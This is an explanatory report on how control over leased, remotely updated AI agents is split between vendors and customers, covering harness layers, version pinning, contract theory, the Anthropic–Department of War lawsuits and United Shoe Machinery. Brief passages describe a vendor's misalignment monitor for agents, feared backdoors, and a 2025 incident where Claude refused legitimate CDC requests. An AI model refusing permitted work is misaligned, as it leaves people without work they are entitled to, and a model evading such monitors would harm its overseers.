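# Who controls leased AI agents that vendors update remotely

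## How AI agents are leased and updated

A leased AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a paying customer while the vendor that supplies it keeps the underlying model and the ability to change it. Unlike a chatbot, which replies and then waits, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out through software, checks the result and plans the next step, until the task is finished or it needs a person.

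Customers usually lease AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Of these, 23 were fully closed products, and nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Many companies that sell agents therefore lease the underlying model from another company. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, sells an agent builder called Breeze that runs only on OpenAI's models and selects the model automatically. A business that uses Breeze depends on both HubSpot and OpenAI, though it normally deals only with HubSpot.

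### The layers of an agent

The parts of an agent can have different owners. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), tools, and the environment it runs in. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software that turns a model's output into actions and keeps track of the work. Questions of control require slightly finer distinctions, so this report divides an agent into six layers.

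The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so vendors of closed models keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud partner's. A vendor can replace the weights a service uses without changing anything on the customer's premises.

Besides the weights, an agent includes the vendor's instructions and the harness, the program that runs the loop, recovers from errors and condenses the history of a long task when it outgrows the model's working memory. Customers can write their own harness and call the model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's, or they can lease the harness too. In the product that Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes, the customer chooses the model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic supplies the harness and keeps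 changing it. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), engineers added resets to the harness because an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to cut work short as its memory filled up. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

Changes at this layer can matter as much as a new model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 rose from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems when developers put it in an agent loop, without changing its weights. That score beat the stronger GPT-4 answering in one go. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change to prompts, models or interfaces can alter behaviour that somebody has already tested and accepted. It also describes a problem specific to long-running agents, which is that an update can arrive halfway through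 a task. Anthropic dealt with this in its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one.

Safety filters are separate programs that inspect requests, answers or actions and block some of them. The vendor controls these filters and can retune them at any time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one such filter for agents. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions in a consequential matter, such as deleting data or sending sensitive files, and it can stop the conversation. The customer has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Because the review runs while the agent works, an action may be complete before the filter stops the conversation, and stopping does not undo it. The filter does not cover requests that the customer chooses to send through one of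 OpenAI's older interfaces, though other safety checks still apply.

An agent acts through services called tools. The vendor supplies some, such as web search and file editing, and can change them remotely. The customer connects others, such as its own databases or accounting software, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that 20 of the 30 agents in the index support. The company that makes the accounting software can change it too. The customer can disconnect any of these tools.

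The customer normally sets the permissions that determine what an agent may do with its tools. In Anthropic's apps, a user can mark each action as always allowed, blocked or requiring approval. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. The vendor's software enforces these settings, so the customer relies on the vendor to keep enforcing them the same way after an update.

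The last part is the computer the agent acts on, which may be a virtual machine at the vendor or one that the customer runs. Anthropic offers both. If the customer runs the machine, the agent's code, files and network traffic stay inside the customer's systems, but the loop still runs at Anthropic, which also stores the session history. The customer therefore gains control over where the agent works, but little control over how it works.

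### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the vendor-hosted service. The vendor runs the model and usually the harness, and the customer reaches both over the internet.

Some customers instead use the model inside their own cloud account or closed network, with widely varying degrees of control. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers models from several makers through accounts that customers control, on machines that AWS controls. The makers cannot access the accounts where AWS deploys their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The same page rules out sharing customers' data with the makers, but AWS's retention rules now contain an exception. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers choose whether Bedrock keeps their prompts and outputs, but for certain models AWS requires a setting that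 lets it keep the data and share it with the maker.

A closed network can further limit the maker's control. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Newsday reported the related claim that the company cannot manipulate Claude in classified military networks. Anthropic was then fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had an incentive to emphasize its lack of control. The claim is at least technically plausible, since a remote update needs a connection.

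When a customer leases a robot or other device, the computer, and sometimes the model weights, are in the customer's building. The vendor stays connected to the device and updates its software remotely. Such devices commonly accept only software with the vendor's digital signature, so the customer can unplug the device but can't change its software or undo an update.

Instead of leasing, a customer can run a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights the maker publishes, on hardware it chooses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that controls that depend on a vendor's platform are then less effective. Further training can also remove safeguards inside the model, though controls outside it can persist. The customer also takes on the engineering. Liu expects institutions with fewer resources to end up on hosted systems that they cannot easily inspect, modify or replace.

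### Five powers

Control over an agent consists of five powers. Changing an agent means altering any of its layers. Stopping it can mean ending one task, cutting off one customer or withdrawing the model from everyone. Restoring it means bringing back an earlier version after an update. Observing it means seeing what it does in enough detail to reconstruct a mistake. Excluding means deciding who may use it. OpenAI, for instance, offers its biology model GPT-6 Rosalind only to organisations it has approved.

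| Power | Vendor-hosted service | Customer's cloud account or closed network | Leased robot or device | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Vendor: weights, filters and usually harness. Customer: own instructions, connected tools, permissions | Maker supplies new versions; the cloud company or network operator installs them | Vendor, through the update link | Customer |
| Stop | Customer: its own tasks and use. Vendor: all three levels | Customer and cloud company; in a closed network, the operator | Customer by cutting the power; vendor if it has built in a remote lock | Customer, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
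| Restore | Customer only among versions still on offer; otherwise vendor | Cloud company while it serves the old version; in a closed network, whoever kept a copy | Vendor, as a rule | Customer, from a saved copy |
| Observe | Vendor, plus customer through the logs it gets | Customer; maker only where data flows back | Both, if the device reports to the vendor | Customer |
| Exclude | Vendor decides which customers; customer decides which staff | Maker and cloud company at the point of access; the operator inside a closed network | Vendor through the lease; customer on site | Nobody in practice, once the weights are public |

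The entries describe the usual case, but products within a column differ. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways for a user to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only choice was to halt every agent or retract the whole deployment. Ten agents gave customers detailed traces of their actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit.

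Contracts can transfer some of these powers. Some companies hire an integrator, a firm that assembles agents from other companies' products. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) advises these customers to settle who may suspend an agent, reduce its authority or roll back a release, and to secure access to logs, prompts and model version identifiers. The resulting contract binds the integrator but not the model's maker, which owes the customer only what its own terms provide. When no contract settles a matter, the party with residual control decides it.

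### Model names, pinned versions and retirement

Customers choose a model by name, but vendors can change which model some names refer to. OpenAI's `chat-latest` refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI warns in *Chat Latest* that it will regularly update the underlying version. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the name was introduced on 28 May 2026 and switched to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A business that built on it in May had therefore run on four different models by the autumn without changing its own code. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

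A short model name can also refer to different models depending on the cloud platform and software version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, `opus` has selected Opus 5.5 on Google's cloud platform and the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. Anthropic notes that earlier releases of Claude Code map such names to even older models.

The alternative is version pinning, in which the customer specifies one fixed version and stays on it until the vendor retires it. Fixed versions used to be easy to spot because their names included a date. Anthropic dropped the date with its Claude 4.6 generation, but it commits in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and to release any updated version under a new one. OpenAI describes "snapshots" as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent, but *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the plain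 name for OpenAI's most capable model, with no dated snapshot.

Pinning a model version fixes less than customers may assume. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed, but it can still change the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word of the output. The company says customers who notice odd behaviour on a stable model ID should first suspect an infrastructure update. OpenAI can also change a model without renaming it. In September 2026 it repaired a fault that had degraded how two GPT-6 models read images, kept their names, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests.

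Every pinned model version also has an end date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. It also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, typically a year after release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and perhaps as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires, and some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps an old model running past its shutdown date. The same model can have a different end date on another platform, since Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages follow their own schedules. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also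 shuts down the versions that customers have trained further on their own data.

### A wholesaler's invoice agent

Suppose a food wholesaler leases an agent to check invoices and pay suppliers. The agent reads each invoice from a mailbox, compares it with the order and the delivery record, and instructs the bank to pay. The wholesaler lets it pay known suppliers up to €5,000 without approval, but someone in the accounts department must approve any larger payment or new bank account. The vendor hosts everything except the wholesaler's mailbox, records and bank connection. The wholesaler has pinned the model version.

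On the first day, the wholesaler can rewrite the agent's instructions, lower the €5,000 limit, disconnect a tool or pick another model from the vendor's list. It cannot change the weights, the harness or the filters. The vendor can change the harness and filters overnight without changing the pinned model version.

The accounts department can stop the agent but cannot keep it running against the vendor's will. It can interrupt a payment run, and if the vendor's controls fail, it can go to the bank and revoke the agent's access, which works whatever the vendor does. If a filter halts the agent after 40 of 60 payments, someone has to work out which 20 suppliers are still waiting for their money.

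The power to restore is the weakest of the five. The wholesaler can restore its own old instructions and limits if it saved them. It can return to an earlier model only while the vendor still offers one, and it cannot bring back an earlier harness or filter.

How much the wholesaler can observe depends on the product. A good one provides a log of every model and tool call, which the wholesaler can check against its bank statement, a record the vendor does not control. The wholesaler does not see how the filters produce their results. OpenAI's alerts, for example, may omit the reason, and OpenAI cautions that they are not a complete audit history.

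The wholesaler decides which of its employees may give the agent work, but the vendor decides whether the wholesaler remains a customer and whether a competitor can lease the same agent.

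## What it means to control a leased agent

The wholesaler and its vendor both control the invoice agent in some sense, because "control" can mean four things. Ownership is legal title. The vendor owns the weights and the harness, and the wholesaler owns its records and the money in its bank account. A contractual right is a claim that a court will enforce, such as the wholesaler's right to use the agent until its subscription ends. Technical ability is what a company can do to the agent, whether or not a contract permits it. Practical influence is the power to get others to act without forcing them. For instance, when a vendor announces that it will retire a model, most customers rewrite their software before the retirement date.

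A company can have one kind of control without the others. A vendor that promises not to alter a pinned model gives up the right to change it but still can. A thief with the wholesaler's bank password can make payments but has no right to. It is a mistake to prove one kind of control over a leased agent and then claim another, and the usual argument for vendor control comes close to this mistake.

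### Residual control

No contract between the wholesaler and its vendor can list every future change to the agent. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) based a theory of the firm on such gaps in contracts. They divided the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract assigns, and residual rights, which cover everything the contract leaves out. They defined owning an asset as holding its residual rights.

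Suppose the wholesaler's contract sets the price, the hours of service and how data is handled. The vendor then rewrites the harness so that the agent pays suppliers in a single daily batch instead of as invoices arrive. The contract doesn't cover this change, so the decision is the vendor's because it owns the harness. The wholesaler has the same residual control over its own assets. It can move its records to a new format, for example, even if the agent then reads them badly.

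Grossman and Hart cared about these gaps because they affect how much each side is willing to invest. In their model, two parties first spend money that pays off fully only if they keep working together, and later bargain over whatever the contract left open. Each gets what it could have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose reorganising its records around the agent would cost the wholesaler €60,000 and save it €100,000. If the reorganised records are useless without this agent, the vendor can demand a higher price once the wholesaler has spent the money, and an even split of the savings leaves the wholesaler with €50,000. The wholesaler foresees this and does not invest, although the investment is worth more than it costs. If it owned the agent and could run it alone, it would keep the full €100,000 and invest.

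The vendor also invests, on a much larger scale, and would spend less on training if customers could take the weights and bargain afterwards. Grossman and Hart conclude, roughly, that residual control should go to the party whose investment matters more to the result. Their example is the client list in insurance. The salesperson tends to own the list where the business depends heavily on the salesperson's effort to find clients who stay, and the insurer tends to own it elsewhere. For the invoice agent, the same reasoning favours leaving the weights with the vendor and giving the wholesaler the instructions, payment rules and logs that its own staff have built up.

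Hart and John Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed ownership to a single right, the right to exclude other people from the asset. This right gives the owner influence over anyone whose work is worth more with the asset, because they have a reason to please the owner. The wholesaler's accounts staff have learned to work with this agent and are less productive without it, so they depend on the vendor, which does not employ them. Hart and Moore also concluded that one party should own assets that are useless apart. Weights and a harness designed around them are nearly useless apart, but the wholesaler's records would still be useful without either if another vendor's agent could read them.

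### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone can have the first without the second if they don't know enough to use their right to decide. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects, some of them disastrous, and each can make an effort to find out which are good. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss approves his recommendation, because picking blindly would be worse. If the boss finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e.

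At the wholesaler, the accounts department must approve every payment above €5,000. Suppose its staff examine one in five of these payments closely, and the agent has a clear recommendation for 95% of all of them. The staff then decide 20% of the payments themselves, follow the agent's recommendation on another 76% (0.8 × 0.95), and send 4% back unresolved. The accounts department has all of the formal authority but about a fifth of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole showed that a boss who oversees more subordinates tends to leave more real authority to each, and the wholesaler would have the same problem if it leased ten agents without hiring another clerk.

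The boss loses less by this when the subordinate's aims are closer to hers, and a remote update can change how close they are. If the vendor makes the agent less strict about duplicate invoices, the change affects three-quarters of the large payments, even though the wholesaler's approval rule stays the same. Similarly, the wholesaler has the formal authority to stay on its pinned model version or move to a new one, but the vendor knows far more about both, and a customer that runs no tests of its own will probably follow the vendor's recommendation.

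### The argument for vendor control

The argument is that contracts cannot foresee every change to an agent, so whoever can update the agent decides what the contracts leave open, and because the vendor can update it, the vendor holds residual control.

The first premise is close to certain. Even Anthropic's unusually precise commitment not to alter the weights behind a model ID leaves the company free to change its router and safety classifiers. But a contract can cover changes that nobody foresaw. With enough bargaining power, the wholesaler could insist on a clause that forbids any change without its consent. The first premise therefore shows that there will be gaps, but not who will fill them.

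The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which moves from one kind of control to another. Grossman and Hart treat residual control as a right that comes with ownership, while the second premise derives it from technical ability. The vendor of a hosted agent usually has both the right and the ability, so this step is easy to miss. If a contract separates the two, the premise is still right about what happens first but may be wrong about the final outcome. A vendor that breaks a no-change clause still changes the agent that night, but the wholesaler can sue, and a court may award damages or order the vendor to reverse the change. Courts can also fill some gaps in the contract, for example with a duty to act in good faith, but none of this undoes a payment that went out on Tuesday.

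The third premise is true of hosted services, at least for the weights, the filters and usually the harness, but false for an open-weight model running on the customer's own hardware.

One objection is that the wholesaler, as the customer, holds the credentials and so decides what the agent can reach, even if the vendor may decide how it behaves. A payment limit that the bank enforces, for example, will survive any update. This objection weakens the second premise most, because it shows that the party who can update the agent does not decide everything. However, the wholesaler can use the credentials only to block the agent's actions, not to make it work as it did before an update. The wholesaler also has to notice that something is wrong, and payment limits won't catch an agent that pays the right suppliers a few days too early.

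A second objection is that reputation restrains vendors, because a vendor that treats its customers badly will lose them. That is a reason to expect vendors to decide decently, but they still decide, so the objection refutes none of the three premises. The expectation is sound when an update breaks the same function for thousands of customers, who can compare their experiences. It is less reliable when a vendor quietly retunes a filter or when a change hurts only one customer. Many of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined offer little or no usage monitoring, so customers would struggle to trace a problem to an update.

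The third objection is that the customer can leave. In the wholesaler example, if the reorganised records would save €40,000 with a rival's agent, the wholesaler can count on that amount before it bargains with the vendor. It then splits the remaining €60,000 evenly and ends up with €70,000, enough to justify its €60,000 investment. Being able to leave is therefore valuable even if the wholesaler never does. It reduces what the vendor can gain by abusing its residual control over the agent, but the vendor keeps that control. A wholesaler that does leave usually gives the same power to another vendor, and leaving gets more expensive as its staff and software adapt to one product.

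For hosted agents, then, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. The vendor decides first on any agent behaviour the contract leaves open, within limits that the customer enforces through systems the vendor does not run. A 2026 dispute over a model that its vendor could not access was a harder test of the third premise.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, used a version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

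The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that using that act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the label on 27 February. The department then set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

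The department's technical case came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael took this as a serious reason to fear that the company might shut off its software. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the department acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it that the company had no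 objection to that use.

Anthropic told the district court, as it told the appeals court, that its role ends when it hands over a model to the department or a contractor, and that it can neither see nor control the deployed copy. Anthropic also cannot patch a model the way other companies patch software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

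On this account, Anthropic had a contractual right to forbid two uses, but it could enforce that right on the deployed copy only through any refusals it had already trained into the model, and it could not directly detect a breach. Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. Even if he remembered correctly, the department could have broken the contract by going ahead without calling, and Claude could not have checked whether anyone had called.

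### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models, and she called the usage policy a "purely contractual" limit. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, though the department remained free to choose another vendor.

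A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. A panel voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended heavily on those verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, and neither meaning requires a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does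 it". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objected that the court had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The two rulings do not formally conflict, because the definitions differ. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, but the judges saw the same facts about control very differently.

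The sharpest difference concerned future versions of Claude. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides in April whether Anthropic could affect its models, or updates to them, before or after delivery. By the hearing in May, control after delivery mattered less. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas as telling the lawyers to forget "the concern about the kill switch in real time", since the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. In the September opinion, the majority turned to control before delivery. It reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

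Lin treated new versions as something the department could check. The department tests each one before approving it for use, and nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases. A new version gives the customer a chance to refuse, but it also brings in whatever the vendor has decided since the last one. Which matters more depends on how long the customer can manage with the old version.

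The judges also differed over restrictions inside the model. Michael had feared hidden ones, but Lin found nothing in the record to show how a backdoor would work. The D.C. Circuit majority relied instead on restrictions that Anthropic openly says it builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin's order describes one such incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a vendor's restrictions can block legitimate public work without malice or remote interference after delivery. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the general commercial model.

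In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the act as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", CCIA reports. She did not think it covered a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. On that reading, a secret refusal in the next version of Claude could be a supply chain risk, but a restriction that Anthropic had disclosed would not be. The court would not have to predict which restrictions Anthropic might openly adopt later.

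After the government's concession about black-box models, distrust was the only factor specific to Anthropic left in the California case, and Lin doubted that it was genuine. The morning after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive settings. This is good evidence that officials did not expect sabotage. It is a weaker answer to Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the D.C. Circuit, who warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", because even an honest company could announce a third ban next year.

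The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) relies on timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the department acted only when negotiations broke down. Henderson saw a threat to the next supplier, which would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a supply chain risk too.

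Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the department, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The two sides disagreed about whether the department could also label the company a security risk and keep the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

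On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

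### What the vendor keeps after delivery

When a vendor cannot reach the installed copy, the third premise is false for as long as the customer keeps using that copy. The vendor cannot stop the model or watch it work, and the customer can go back to an earlier version if it has saved one. Michael's scenario, in which Anthropic disables Claude during an operation, requires a connection that the government never showed to exist.

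But the vendor's earlier decisions remain in the weights, so a model that refuses certain tasks still refuses them on a disconnected network. The vendor also decides how to train the next version and whether to offer it to this customer. This is the power to exclude that Hart and Moore described, applied to an asset the customer does not yet have. Its strength depends on how quickly the installed model falls behind. A military whose rivals keep adopting better models cannot wait long for a replacement, while a wholesaler that only needs to check invoices might use the same model for years.

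Every maker of a closed model has this power, including those that accept the department's terms. An "all lawful uses" clause permits the department to use a model for a task, but it does not ensure that the model will do the task. A vendor could sign the clause and still deliver a version that refuses, perhaps as an accident of training. The department could then complain of a breach, but to avoid depending on that version it would need good tests, a saved copy of the old model and preferably a second supplier.

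The department has the formal authority to accept or reject each new version, but its real authority depends on its tests. Its evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. They can catch a refusal on any task they include, but they may miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. If the tests were poor, the department would be approving the vendor's choices much as the wholesaler's staff approve payments they have not examined.

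The wholesaler could be in a similar position if its vendor agreed to install the whole agent on the wholesaler's own server and keep no connection to it. Then the vendor could no longer change the filters overnight. If suppliers adopted an invoice format that the old model could not read, the wholesaler would need a new version, and the vendor would have decided how that version behaves. But the wholesaler could first run the new version on last year's invoices, with the bank disconnected, and compare the payments it proposed with the ones the wholesaler had made.

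## What leasing did to control in other industries

The wholesaler would depend less on its vendor if it could buy a copy of the agent instead of renting access. Shoe manufacturers and computer users once could not buy their machines either, because the dominant makers would only lease them. Makers of tractors, trains and robots have since sold their products but kept control of the software inside. Leased agents combine a lease with vendor-controlled software, and these cases help separate the effects of the two.

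### Why a monopolist prefers to lease

*Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) argues that a monopolist will struggle to sell long-lasting machines at a high price. Once the customers who value the machines most have bought one, they won't need another for years, so the monopolist can earn more by cutting the price and selling to everyone else. The keenest customers foresee the cut and refuse to pay the high price. Leasing avoids the problem because every customer has to keep paying, so a later price cut would also reduce what the keenest customers pay.

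Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, modeled the argument over two periods. Suppose a machine lasts for both periods and costs nothing to make or run, and money later is worth as much as money now. The price of using a machine for one period is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of machines in use.

A monopolist that leases earns Q × (100 − Q) in each period, which is highest when Q is 50. It therefore leases 50 machines at a price of 50 and earns 2,500 per period, or 5,000 in total. The users' surplus, which is what the machines are worth to them minus what they pay, is ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250 per period, or 2,500 in total.

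For a monopolist that sells, the calculation starts with the second period. If it has already sold Q₁ machines, they are still working, and it can sell Q₂ more at a price of 100 − Q₁ − Q₂. Its best choice is Q₂ = (100 − Q₁)/2, which makes the second-period price (100 − Q₁)/2 as well. Buyers in the first period get one period's use, worth 100 − Q₁ to the last of them, and a machine that will still be worth the second-period price. They will therefore pay 1.5 × (100 − Q₁). The monopolist's total revenue is

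1.5 × Q₁ × (100 − Q₁) + (100 − Q₁)²/4,

which is highest when 100 − 2.5Q₁ = 0, so Q₁ is 40. It sells 40 machines at 90 and later 30 more at 30, and earns 3,600 + 900 = 4,500. With 40 machines in use and then 70, the users' surplus is ½ × 40² + ½ × 70² = 3,250.

| | Leasing | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use, first period | 50 | 40 |
| Machines in use, second period | 50 | 70 |
| Price | 50 per period | 90, then 30 |
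| Monopolist's revenue | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Users' surplus | 2,500 | 3,250 |

The seller could also earn 5,000 by selling 50 machines at 100 and then stopping. But after the first period it could make another 625 by selling 25 more at 25, so nobody would believe a promise to stop. Buyers who expected those extra sales would pay only 75, leaving the seller with 4,375. Leasing is worth 500 to the monopolist and costs users 750.

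Unlike this machine, AI services are expensive to run and improve quickly. If the computing for each period's use cost 20, the monopolist's gain from leasing would fall from 500 to 320. In the extreme case, where a new version makes the old one worthless by the second period, every buyer returns to the market and the seller earns 5,000, the same as a lessor.

Competition weakens the argument further. Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986), in *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, showed that a monopolist that expects a rival does best by both renting and selling. *The Leasing Monopolist*, a law review article by Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990), gives one reason. A lessor still owns the machines in use, so it will hesitate to start a price war that would lower their value. A rival knows this and is more willing to enter.

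Agent vendors compete with one another, so Coase's argument probably explains little of their preference for leasing. They have a stronger motive to lease because weights, unlike machines, can be copied at almost no cost. A vendor that sold them without restrictions would have to compete with copies its customers made.

### United Shoe Machinery

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation dominated the U.S. shoe machinery market for half a century. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1953), Judge Charles Wyzanski of the federal district court in Massachusetts estimated that United met between 75% and 95% of the demand for shoe machinery, probably about 85%. United offered 342 types of machine. It would lease but not sell 178 of them, including the complicated ones that mattered most to a factory.

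United's standard lease ran for ten years. Its staff could enter the factory at any time to inspect, repair, alter or add to a machine, much as an agent vendor can change its harness overnight. The shoemaker could not alter the machine without written consent and had to buy all its parts from United. United could also attach a counter that the shoemaker was forbidden to touch, and the lease required monthly reports of the work done on each machine.

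United's employees recorded the rival machines they saw on their visits. The company's files held about 76,000 of these reports, and its research and patent departments received copies. Similarly, the vendor of a hosted agent can often see which other companies' products a customer connects to the agent. How far the vendor may use that knowledge depends on the contract.

United's leases made it expensive for a shoemaker to switch to a rival's machines. A "full capacity" clause required the shoemaker to use United's machine for all the work the machine could do. United enforced the clause only against shoemakers who switched to a competitor's machine, not against those who switched to hand work. It also let shoemakers exchange a machine early for another United model, but charged them part of the remaining rent if they replaced it with a competitor's. When the shoe company Florsheim tried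 to replace five United machines between 1931 and 1935, United held it to the leases. United's president admitted in court that the full capacity clause deterred factories from taking on competitors' machines.

United was more generous than its contracts required in other respects. The lease made shoemakers pay for repairs, but United did not charge for the labour. For 25 years it also waived a requirement to insure the machines, doing so by letter so that it could withdraw the waiver later. Wyzanski found no sign that United had used such policies to reward or punish particular customers, but he still concluded that its power to change them gave it more psychological and economic control than a seller would have. That power is an example of residual control. Customers who lease agents depend on similar goodwill whenever a vendor does more for them than its terms require.

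Shoemakers gained a good deal from the arrangement. People with little capital could open a factory and exchange old machines for new models. Their machinery cost per pair of shoes was about the same as that of much larger competitors. Many of the biggest manufacturers had started small this way. Almost no shoemaker complained about the arrangement at the trial, although Wyzanski could not tell whether they were satisfied, afraid or merely used to it.

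The judge refused to break up the company. The *Final Decree* (1953) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts required United to offer for sale every type of machine it leased, on terms that did not make leasing substantially more attractive than buying. It limited leases to five years and let shoemakers return a machine after one year for at most three months' extra rent, whatever they replaced it with. United also had to drop the full capacity clause and charge separately for repairs.

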